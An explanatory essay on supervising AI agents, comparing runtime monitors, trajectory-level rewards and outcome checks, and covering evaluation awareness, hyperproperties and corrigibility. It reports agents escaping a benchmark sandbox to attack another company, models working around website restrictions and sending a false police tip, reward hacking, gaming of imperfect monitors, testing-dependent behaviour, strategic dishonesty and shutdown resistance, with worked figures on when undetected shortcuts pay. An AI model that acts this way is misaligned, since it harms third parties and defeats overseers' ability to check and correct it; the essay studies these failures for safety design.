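Some violations during tests affect the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A scorer that compares answers with a key couldn't have detected the escape, the attack or the messages.

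In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described smaller cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported the same month that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

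## Do checks on the whole trajectory close the gap?

A record of the run would expose many of the violations that a final-state check misses. A designer can use that record to block a forbidden step when the agent attempts it, or to lower the agent's reward after the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses one finite automaton for both. The automaton allows or blocks each pending tool call while the agent works, and can score the recorded run afterwards.

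If the airline uses blocking, the cancellation tool won't run until the agent has verified the customer. With a trajectory-level reward, the cancellation goes through even if the agent skips verification, and the agent loses its reward if a reviewer notices. Blocking and rewarding differ in which rules they can enforce, and even more in what happens when the check is wrong.

### What a monitor can prevent

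Fred Schneider, who had helped to define liveness in 1985, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce nothing but safety properties. The core of the argument is short:

1. The monitor decides from the run so far. It doesn't know what the agent will do next.
2. Suppose a run breaks the rule. To enforce the rule, the monitor must halt that run at some point, after a finite beginning α.
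3. Any other run that starts with α looks the same at that point, so the monitor halts it too.
4. A correct monitor never halts an acceptable run, so no acceptable run starts with α. That makes α a bad prefix.

Every violation therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property. "Eventually cancel" has no bad prefix, and halting a call before the agent has cancelled only ensures that it never will.

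Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "Answer the customer within a minute" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. The monitor also has to detect the forbidden step before it takes effect, which it can't do if the step happens inside a script it can't inspect.

Tools for agents usually refuse the forbidden call and let the run continue instead of halting it. If the airline's agent tries to cancel before verifying the customer, it can still verify them and try again. Li and colleagues mention that later theory covers monitors that do more than halt a run. For example, a monitor could hold back a cancellation until the agent has verified the customer.

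A reward given at the end of the run can enforce duties too, because every LTLf formula is true or false by then. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, a finished run fails exactly when the automaton would have rejected it at some earlier point. This equivalence can break for "every refund request gets a response". The automaton blocks nothing while a response may still come, and if the session ends without one, the run fails with no step left to block.

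The airline can therefore block unverified cancellations and base the reward on the final database alone.

### Tools that check an agent's calls

Several recent systems put software between the agent and its tools, keep a record of the calls so far, and check the next call against written rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system, Agent-C, on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. Under one of its rules, the agent may open an order only if it has already found the customer's account by email and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C applies the rule while the language model is writing the tool call. If the call would break the rule, the model writes another, until one complies or the retries run out.

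Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of conforming to the policies from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. The 100% is close to guaranteed, since the tool allows only calls that satisfy its rules. More interestingly, the agents didn't become less useful. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. That measure excludes successes that break the policy, so some of the gain may come from completing the same tasks within the policy rather than completing more tasks.

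A poor guardrail can be worse than having none. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of them within the policy when unrestricted, 53.3% with Agent-C, and only 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output.

VIGIL, a system by Li and colleagues, turns each pending call and the record so far into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the call would break a rule. If so, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the events responsible. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violating runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It also helped find 34 confirmed violations among 216 runs of skills that companies had published.

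The precision would be lower where violations are rarer. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 10%. If the rate were 5%, and the agent broke a rule in one run in a hundred, about five alarms in six would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent check again, but not if it ends the call.

Alamdari and colleagues instead have a language model label the events and an algorithm work out after each one what the rule still requires, much as in the construction of the airline's reward machine. They found that language models working alone judged compliance with such rules less accurately as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and kinds of event grew. With the algorithm doing the temporal reasoning, small models matched or beat leading ones that judged alone, although a wrong label still leads to a wrong verdict.

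Their system can also act before a violation is certain. It estimates the risk of a future violation, for instance by sampling ways the run might continue, and can change the agent's input or replace its output. In their experiments, such interventions significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance. The system could remind an agent about an unpaid invoice, which a monitor that only halts the run can't do, but a reminder doesn't guarantee that the agent pays.

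Xiao and colleagues build their rules from simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. The check uses no language model, so its verdicts are reproducible and it takes far less time than asking a model. Each rule also separates what the environment must supply from what the agent must do. If the approval service returns invalid data, the failure is attributed to the service, so the agent would not be penalised for it in a reward based on the verdict.

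These checks don't help much with false statements, which made up a large share of the violations that Cao and colleagues found in successful airline runs. A pattern can detect that the agent mentioned a refund, but not whether what it said was true. For rules that depend on whether a statement is true, the designer may have to rely on a fallible judge and a reward.

### Rewards when the check misses violations

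In the running example, withholding the reward from detected shortcuts makes them unprofitable once the detection probability d exceeds about 0.26, where 0.95(1 − d) falls below 0.70. That figure assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If the reviewer misses some violations, d is the share of transcripts read multiplied by the share of violations recognised. A reviewer who reads 40% of the transcripts and recognises half the violations gives d = 0.20, and the shortcut still earns 0.76. The judge in Im's experiment recognised at most one violation in 11. If a judge that poor read every transcript, the shortcut would still earn at least 0.86. False alarms raise the threshold because they reduce the reward for careful calls. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of proper cancellations, careful calls earn 0.665, and d has to exceed 0.30.

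But the threshold doesn't deter the opportunistic agent, which cancels anyway when verification fails. On the same assumptions as before, it earns 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95(1 − d), ignoring false alarms:

| Detection probability d | Always careful | Always the shortcut | Shortcut only when verification fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
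| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The opportunistic agent earns more expected reward than the careful one at every detection rate below 100%, because once verification has failed, the agent has no reward left to lose.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a task has no permitted solution, an agent that stops earns nothing, and an agent caught breaking the rules loses only the reward. Then breaking the rules is never worse for the agent than stopping, provided it has no other downside. They apply the result to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task. Many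 already had the answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check on their methods that they expected and that OpenAI's grader did not make.

A designer can change this calculation with a penalty or with credit for stopping. If d is 0.3, an unverified cancellation is worth 0.665 − 0.3c, where c is the extra penalty on detection. This falls below zero when c is above about 2.2. Alternatively, the airline could give the agent a credit of more than 0.665 for ending the call when it can't verify the customer. As long as the credit stayed below 1, a careful agent would still get more reward than one that gave up on every call.

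Very large penalties are counterproductive if the reviewer makes mistakes. With 5% false alarms, a careful call is worth 0.70 × (0.95 − 0.05c), which is negative once the penalty c exceeds 19. Above that point, the agent does best by cancelling nothing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds that penalties work only within a limited range, in a model of competing AI systems. In its worked example, selection favours compliance only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Above that range, selection favours systems that merely appear aligned or that escape human control.

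Gans and Holden show that rare audits with heavy penalties can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. If the agent can erase the evidence and still come out ahead, no penalty or audit rate is enough to deter it. More auditing can even lower the share of violators that get caught, because those that still break the rules conceal more. An airline should therefore secure its logs before it raises penalties.

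### Does training favour violations that nobody notices?

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the problem is more fundamental than a badly chosen penalty. Baum considers an agent that gains reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. Training can also favour reasoning that justifies the violation, even if the reasoning itself is never scored. More training may then make the agent better at avoiding detection, and so less safe.

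*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an email agent that must keep its client's messages confidential while negotiating a deal. The first never discloses them. The second discloses them only when that would close the deal and nobody would notice. When a disclosure would be noticed, both versions behave the same and get the same reward. In runs that the trainer scores but where a disclosure goes unnoticed, the second version closes more deals and gets more reward. Runs that nobody scores don't affect training. So training sometimes favours the second version and never favours the first.

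How much this matters depends on whether the agent can tell where a violation would go unnoticed. If the airline picks transcripts at random after each call, the agent can't predict which ones will be checked, and the threshold of 0.26 applies to every call. But a judge's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose it detects every unverified cancellation in chats and none on the phone, and chats and phone calls are equally common. The average detection rate is 0.5, well above the threshold, but an agent that verifies customers in chats and takes the shortcut on the phone still earns 0.825, compared with 0.70 for one that always verifies.

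The training record may not reveal such a blind spot. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers an indistinguishable pair of possible training runs, one with cheating and one without, that leave identical records. A monitor that uses only the record is as likely to flag the run without cheating as the run with it.

Baum and colleagues claim only that training selects for conditional compliance, not that every trained model has learned it. A model may start out with habits that keep it from ever trying the shortcut on the phone, in which case it never receives the extra reward. Some experiments show the predicted pattern. In one task of *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training made agents do more real work whether or not their use of a resource was restricted. When it was restricted, profitable violations also rose sharply.

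For rules that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues conclude that designers should make the violation unavailable to the agent instead of penalizing it. This argument for blocking holds for any rule whose violations someone can specify in advance. A block used only after training has another advantage over a reward, because a violation that slips through does harm once but doesn't teach the agent to repeat it. But if developers train the agent with the block in place, the agent can learn to use whatever the block misses.

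### Using a monitor without putting it in the reward

In October, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, had already proposed a way around part of this problem. Their method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from a run, and leaves the reward alone. It works as follows:

1. The trainer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, RETAIN and FORGET.
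2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag a run, both sets learn from it. If it does, only FORGET learns.
4. In between, the model practises with only RETAIN switched on, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, the trainer removes FORGET.

Flagged and unflagged runs get the same reward here, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. Ideally, the habit of cheating ends up in FORGET and is removed with it.

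Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating. Their monitor always caught one kind and never the other two. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to cheat in most runs. Penalizing flagged runs eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could catch, but the model then cheated in another way in about 26% of runs. A larger penalty made little difference because it never applied to cheating that the monitor missed. A developer relying on that monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

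With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of runs before the trainer removed FORGET, and in almost none afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. Routing the flagged runs mattered, because adding and removing the neurons without it left cheating at about 22%.

The undetected kinds of cheating never became established in this experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward from detectable cheating has little to gain from the other kinds. For the airline, relying on this would mean letting the agent skip verification freely during training and removing the habit later, which is acceptable with simulated customers but not real ones.

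The evidence is still limited. Ward and colleagues used simple monitors rather than language model judges, and chose settings in which penalties were known to fail. Their reinforcement learning experiments had a single exchange per task. A larger test on multi-step coding used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded runs, with one training run per method. When told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods had similarly low rates of cheating.

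GRAFT can also fail outright. If the model comes to cheat in every run, there are no honest runs to learn from. If what FORGET learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating, removing it leaves those kinds in place. Removing it may also take away useful skills, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

Penalties don't always fail. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat on coding problems in every training run and ended up cheating 79% of the time. Penalising flagged runs reduced the cheating and worked better than discarding them, although less accurate monitors reduced coding performance more. Penalties seem to work when the model can learn little from the monitor's mistakes, but nobody has measured how often that is the case in practice. Anthropic has said that improving monitoring and reducing reward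 hacking get harder as models advance. It has also added a cybersecurity task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, a situation where stopping earns nothing.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

A rule about the trajectory can be wrong even if the check applies it perfectly. Kamath and colleagues' example rule accepts only a lookup by email. Taken literally, it would block an agent that verified the customer by name and zip code, which the shop's policy allows.

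An unnecessarily strict rule also makes cheating more attractive. In the running example, 30% of careful calls fail because customers can't remember their email address. If two thirds of these customers could give a name and zip code, accepting those instead would raise the success rate of careful calls to 0.90. The detection rate needed to deter an agent that always takes the shortcut would then fall from 0.26 to about 0.05. The airline should check whether it can relax the rule before paying for a better monitor.

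Designers often go further and compare the run with a reference sequence of steps. Suppose a customer's request needs five different tool calls, including the identity check and the cancellation. These can come in 120 orders. The rule "verify before cancelling" permits 60 of them, but a comparison with a single reference sequence permits only one. If the airline has no objection to the other 59, the comparison penalises the agent for using an acceptable order.

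Rewarding prescribed steps can also keep an agent using a poor method. If the airline rewards its agent for opening a customer's reservations one by one, and later adds a tool that searches them all at once, an agent that uses the new tool finds the same duplicates faster but loses reward. An outcome-level reward would let the agent discover the improvement without anyone rewriting the rule. Anthropic's guide to testing agents advises against checking for an exact sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect.

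Trajectory checks also take more work than outcome checks. Comparing two databases takes a short script, whereas a rule about the run needs labels, a protected log and somebody to update it whenever the policy changes. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can translate written policies into their rule language, which reduces the work of writing the first version. Someone still has to check the translation for omissions, such as the missing "or by name and zip code".

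Outcome checks can also be wrong. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed, the answer keys ruled out a permitted booking and apparently accepted some forbidden changes. But better answer keys would fix both problems without anyone reading the trajectory.

Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta released in 2025, checks only the actions that change something in its simulated apps, such as email and a calendar. The checker compares each of these actions with a reference list and requires it to come after any others that it depends on. Details such as a recipient must match exactly, while a language model judges whether an email contains what it should. Unlike a comparison of final states, this catches an agent that issues a forbidden voucher and then revokes it. The agent can still search and read however it likes.

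Such a check misses the airline's rule, because looking up an account changes nothing and so counts as reading. The airline would have to add the identity check to the actions the checker compares. It could then require a successful match before each cancellation and ignore the agent's other lookups, except any that open another customer's file.

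## Which desired behaviours does no single trajectory show?

A trajectory-level reward can depend on everything in a run, but some requirements depend on facts outside that run. Whether an agent treats two customers equally depends on how it handles both of their calls. Whether a robot could still get back to its starting point depends on doors it may never have tried. Whether an agent meant what it told a customer depends on what it believed, which a record of its words and actions doesn't contain.

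### Equal treatment

Suppose the airline lets its agent decide whether to waive a $50 fee for changing a flight, but wants it to treat equal cases equally. Two customers with the same booking history make the same request in the same words, and differ only in nationality. The agent waives the fee for one and charges the other. Each call follows the policy, because the policy permits both decisions, but together they show unequal treatment.

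No check on single calls can enforce this requirement. The agent treats the customers equally if it waives both fees or charges both, so the check has to pass a waiver and a charge for either customer. That means it also passes a waiver for one and a charge for the other. Numerical rewards for single calls have the same problem. If the two customers are equally common and each call is a separate run, the two equal policies together earn as much as the two unequal ones, for the same reason as with the backup disks, so no such reward can rank both equal policies above both unequal ones.

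Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general definition. An ordinary requirement P is a set of trajectories. If T is the set of all trajectories that a system can produce, the system satisfies P when T ⊆ P, so each trajectory passes or fails alone. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of trajectories, and the system satisfies it when T ∈ H. Equal treatment is the hyperproperty

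H = {T : for all t, t′ ∈ T, if t and t′ agree on the relevant facts, they agree on the decision}

A requirement on an average can also be a hyperproperty. Requiring the mean response time within each run to be under a second is an ordinary requirement, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast. The airline's 10% limit on unverified cancellations is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

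The airline could avoid the comparison by writing a rule for single calls, such as "waive the fee if the original flight was more than two hours late". An agent that follows this rule treats equal cases equally, and a reviewer can check each call alone. But the rule removes the discretion that the airline wanted its agent to have.

### Keeping a secret

Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* describes secrecy as the most prominent use of hyperproperties. Suppose an agent must not reveal to customers which accounts are under investigation for fraud. It writes "one moment, please" to customers under investigation and "just a second" to everyone else. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either transcript, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell whether a customer is under investigation.

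LTL can't express the rule that the agent breaks here, because its formulas describe one trajectory at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, propose HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃). The rule becomes

∀π ∀π′ (G same-input → G same-reply)

If the customer's messages and all facts except the secret are the same in two runs, the agent's replies must be the same too. Equal treatment likewise requires the same replies when only the customer's nationality differs.

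Removing some of an agent's options can break a rule like this. That can't happen with an ordinary requirement, because if every trajectory in T satisfies it, so does every trajectory in a subset of T. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret, although every remaining run was possible before. An airline could make this mistake by adding a filter that blocks "just a second" only on accounts under investigation. If its agent otherwise uses both phrases with all customers, a customer who hears "just a second" knows that their account isn't under investigation.

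### Running the agent twice

In a simulator, the airline can replay the same call with a different nationality or a different secret. If the two transcripts are treated as one record, "the replies match" becomes an ordinary requirement on that record. This technique is called *self-composition*. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA*, a set of slides, recommends it for checking hyperproperties with existing logics. A reward computed from the pair can also encourage equal treatment during training. But after deployment, the airline can only compare customers who happen to be similar.

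A language model's answers also vary by chance, so one mismatched pair proves little. If the agent waives the fee for 40% of one group and 30% of the other, the airline needs about 350 calls from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Some hyperproperties require certain runs to exist, which makes them harder to test. Under one secrecy rule that Clarkson and Schneider discuss, for any two possible runs there must be a third possible run with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. Transcripts alone can't show that a system breaks this rule, because the third run may be possible but not have happened yet.

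### Behaving the same when tested

Developers also want an agent to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this *evaluation invariance* and quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which encourages "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". An honest run in a test can't establish this, because an agent that is honest only in tests would produce the same run.

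*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two models in a *honeypot*, a task that gives the agent a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The older model was more consistent but cheated far more, so consistency alone is worth little.

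The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The tests were expensive, so peralice used only one honeypot and one change to the prompt, chosen as the most telling from an earlier experiment. The line added to the prompt is also obvious and unlike what the model normally sees. peralice originally described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid" in the post's title, but changed the title after becoming less sure that this was true. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, so it may be cautious mainly in environments that look like traps.

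Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective shifted performance in opposite directions. The line in peralice's test included both kinds of information, that this was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded mainly to the second.

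Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed honeypots in real codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Models that recognised a test usually schemed less, but some schemed anyway. Developers therefore can't assume that test results always overstate a model's safety, or correct them by a fixed amount.

### Always being able to return

An agent can satisfy "always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens.

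Suppose a robot enters a storeroom and picks up a parcel, and the run ends there. In one building the storeroom door opens from the inside, and in another it locks behind the robot. The two trajectories are identical, but the robot could have got back out only in the first building. The owner wants it to fetch the parcel in the first building and stay outside in the second. No single trajectory-level reward can express both preferences, because fetching the parcel earns the same reward in both buildings, and so does staying outside.

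Skalse and Abate write a modal reward as R◇(s, a, p), where p stands for the environment's transition probabilities. For example, the robot might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which p allows no way back to the start. They prove two things about Markov rewards:

- In any one environment, some ordinary reward R(s, a) ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does.
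- No ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*.

Setting R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, p₀), where p₀ is the environment's transition probabilities, proves the first statement. The second follows from the definition of "vacuous", since a modal reward is vacuous exactly when a single ordinary reward can match it everywhere. The theorem therefore matters only if useful modal tasks are not vacuous, and the task with the two buildings is one that isn't.

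LTL formulas can't express the task either, since they describe only what happens in a run. *Computation tree logic* can express it because it describes branching possibilities. Its formula AG EF start means that at every point of every possible run, some continuation leads back to the start.

A designer who knows the environment can work out which states the agent can return from and write an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to handle unknown environments. They are probably right about a robot in a large building, but a list of the irreversible actions might be enough for an airline agent with thirteen tools.

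Modal tasks can also make behaviour more robust. If a simulator understates a danger, an agent trained only to stay out of unsafe states may enter one after deployment. Training the agent to avoid states from which it *could* quickly enter an unsafe one gives it a margin for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch how an agent could learn this. Alongside its main task, the agent estimates V(s), the maximum discounted reward it could get from state s if its only goal were to enter an unsafe state. The designer then subtracts V(s′) from the main reward for each move to a new state s′. If γ is 0.7 for this estimate, and entering an unsafe state earns 1 and ends the run, the deduction is 1 when the nearest unsafe state is one step away, 0.24 when it is five steps away and 0.04 when it is ten.

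When the task is to stay able to return to the start, V(s) instead measures how well the agent could get back there. The designer multiplies the main reward by tanh(V(s′)), which is 0 if there is no way back and rises towards 1 as returning gets easier. Skalse and Abate left building and testing the method to future work. They expect the estimates to become accurate if the agent keeps exploring, but a robot may learn that a door locks only after getting locked in, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive in a real warehouse.

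If the designer can copy the environment partway through a run, they can test more directly whether returning was possible by telling the agent in the copy to go back. Success proves that it was, but the agent may also fail because it missed the way.

### Sincerity and motives

A sincere speaker believes what it says, whether or not it is true. An agent can sincerely repeat an outdated departure time, or state the right time while believing it is wrong. For a language model, "believes" has to refer to something measurable, such as its answers in other contexts or what its internal computations represent.

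In Cao and colleagues' airline runs, an agent gave a passenger the wrong departure time. It may have misread the time, or it may have lied to make the flight sound more attractive. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so no reward based on the transcript can penalise the lie without also penalising the mistake.

A model can make deliberate errors that look like incompetence. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* shows that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. A grader without expert knowledge might think the model had given dangerous help. An expert would notice the error, but couldn't tell from one answer whether it was deliberate. More capable models were better at this kind of deception.

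Comparing runs can rule out some explanations. Suppose the airline's agent misstates departure times in 20% of calls where the true time would put the customer off, but in only 2% of other calls. Random carelessness wouldn't produce that difference. The designer can also change the input, for instance by repeating the correct time just before the agent replies. If the error disappears, the agent had probably misread the time.

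These experiments show which facts affect the agent's answers, but not why it gives them. An agent that lies to secure a sale and an agent with a trained habit of quoting attractive times might behave identically in every variation the designer tries. Asking the agent isn't enough to tell them apart, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in its tests for cheating. AISI also reports that the models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem.

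Reading a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, provides evidence that the transcript lacks. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identifies activations linked to test awareness, then strengthens or weakens them and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing such activations made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. These experiments are better evidence that test awareness influences behaviour than a transcript in which the model mentions a test. But changing activations may affect more than the belief researchers are targeting.

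When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it used internal readings to link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A high score on one transcript can't provide that estimate, because it doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness.

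If the designer could reliably read the model's beliefs from its activations, they could add those beliefs to the record of the run. Sincerity would then be an ordinary safety property, G(claim → believed), that a reward machine could check. But finding the right activations requires examples of lies, and the easiest to collect come from models instructed to lie. A detector built on those examples may miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to. Using the detector in the reward would then favour the lies it misses, as with any imperfect monitor.

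## Does deference to human correction need preferences about the course of events?

The airline wants to be able to stop its agent in the middle of a job, even when the agent would do better by its own standards if it carried on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system:

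- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

Deference to human correction is more demanding than the temporal rule "stop when told", which an agent can satisfy by preventing the instruction from arriving. Many researchers add that the agent shouldn't press the shutdown button itself or talk people into pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the demand about talking people into it, because encouraging shutdown may be right if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

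### Byrnes's argument

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) argues that an agent can't be corrigible if it cares only about results. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent with preferences purely over future states ranks its plans only by how the world will be once they are complete, and usually long afterwards.
2. Shutdown usually makes the preferred states less likely, so the agent has a reason to resist it.
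3. Whether people remain in control is a fact about how things unfold, so a ranking of future states can't capture it.

An agent that defers must therefore have some preference that isn't purely about future states.

Suppose the airline's agent cares only that no customer request is open on Friday evening. On Wednesday, its manager decides to switch it off. That would leave requests open on Friday, so the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Many other goals would give it the same reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a model by Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Only the rooms leave it further options, so agents with many different goals tend to avoid shutdown.

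For the third premise, Byrnes contrasts people remaining in control with people winding up in control. The airline's agent could lock its manager out on Wednesday, clear the requests and restore access on Friday. By Friday evening, the manager is in control and no request is open, just as in a week when the agent clears the requests without locking anyone out. A preference about Friday evening alone therefore cannot favour either week.

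The problem remains even if the agent's goal is to bring about whatever future its overseer would prefer. Byrnes warns that such an agent might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn those preferences, and then satisfy them.

Byrnes instead proposes an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. It would also reject a plan to remove its own deference, since that plan would score badly on control.

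If an agent ranks plans by a weighted sum of human control and paperclips made, a takeover that makes enough paperclips will outweigh any fixed value the designer gives to control. Suppose one plan keeps people in control and makes 60 paperclips, while another takes control away and makes 100. The agent will choose the second if control is worth less than 40 paperclips. To rule out such takeovers, the designer would have to give control strict priority or limit how much paperclips can add to the total.

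The agent also has to learn what "remain in control" means. One commenter objected that an agent rewarded by a detector of corrigibility would plan to fool the detector. Byrnes replied that the concept would be part of the agent's own motivation. Someone who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that only made them believe they had saved it. But two people with that goal might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving it. An agent's idea of human control could differ from ours in the same way, and Byrnes regards this as an open problem.

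### Can an agent defer for the sake of results?

Thorstad questions whether agents that want to keep going will resist a request to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent that cares only about results may also stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous.

Suppose carrying on is worth 100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on has an expected value of about 90. If a request to stop raises that estimate to 5%, the expected value falls to −405, so the agent shuts down.

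This works only while the agent thinks the people asking may know something it doesn't. If it is confident that it has considered everything they know, its estimate stays at 0.1% and it carries on. That is a serious weakness, because people most need to stop an agent when it is confidently wrong. Byrnes's argument is therefore more convincing for deference that continues when the agent disagrees than for deference in general.

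Thorstad also points out that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would distinguish between obeying a shutdown request and blocking the shutdown button after one. Caring about respecting people's wishes is already a preference about the course of events, so the example fits Byrnes's conclusion.

### What preferences over histories add

Byrnes originally called the alternative to preferences over future states "preferences over trajectories", but changed this to "any other kind of preference" after commenters found it confusing. The discussion shows why the original term implied too much.

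A preference over histories can still favour seeking power. One commenter said that such preferences are about consequences in the physical world, and cited a finding by Alex Turner that they lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This may be because acting leads to many more histories than end states. Suppose an agent can shut down now or act for ten more steps, with two options at each step. Acting leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories, but perhaps only four end states. Shutdown then comes first one time in five if the agent's preferences rank the end states at random, but only one time in 1,025 if they rank the histories at random.

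Byrnes replied that the term also covers preferences such as not turning left right now, which give an agent little reason to seek power. Byrnes also noted that even goals purely about future states create much less pressure to gain power when they reach only 15 seconds ahead than when they concern the distant future. An agent's incentive to seek power therefore depends on how far ahead its goals reach, as well as on whether they concern states or histories.

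A deeper objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility over histories, a point Byrnes takes from a 2018 essay by Rohin Shah. For example, a restaurant customer might keep paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. The customer seems to be wasting money, but may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. The earlier trick of rewarding an agent for matching a given policy's actions also works for histories, so every policy maximises some utility over them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, but argues that the demand for consistent preferences still pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

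The construction works equally well for an agent that always accepts shutdown and for one that always fights it. So an agent can defer while maximising some utility over histories, but only the content of its preferences can explain why it defers.

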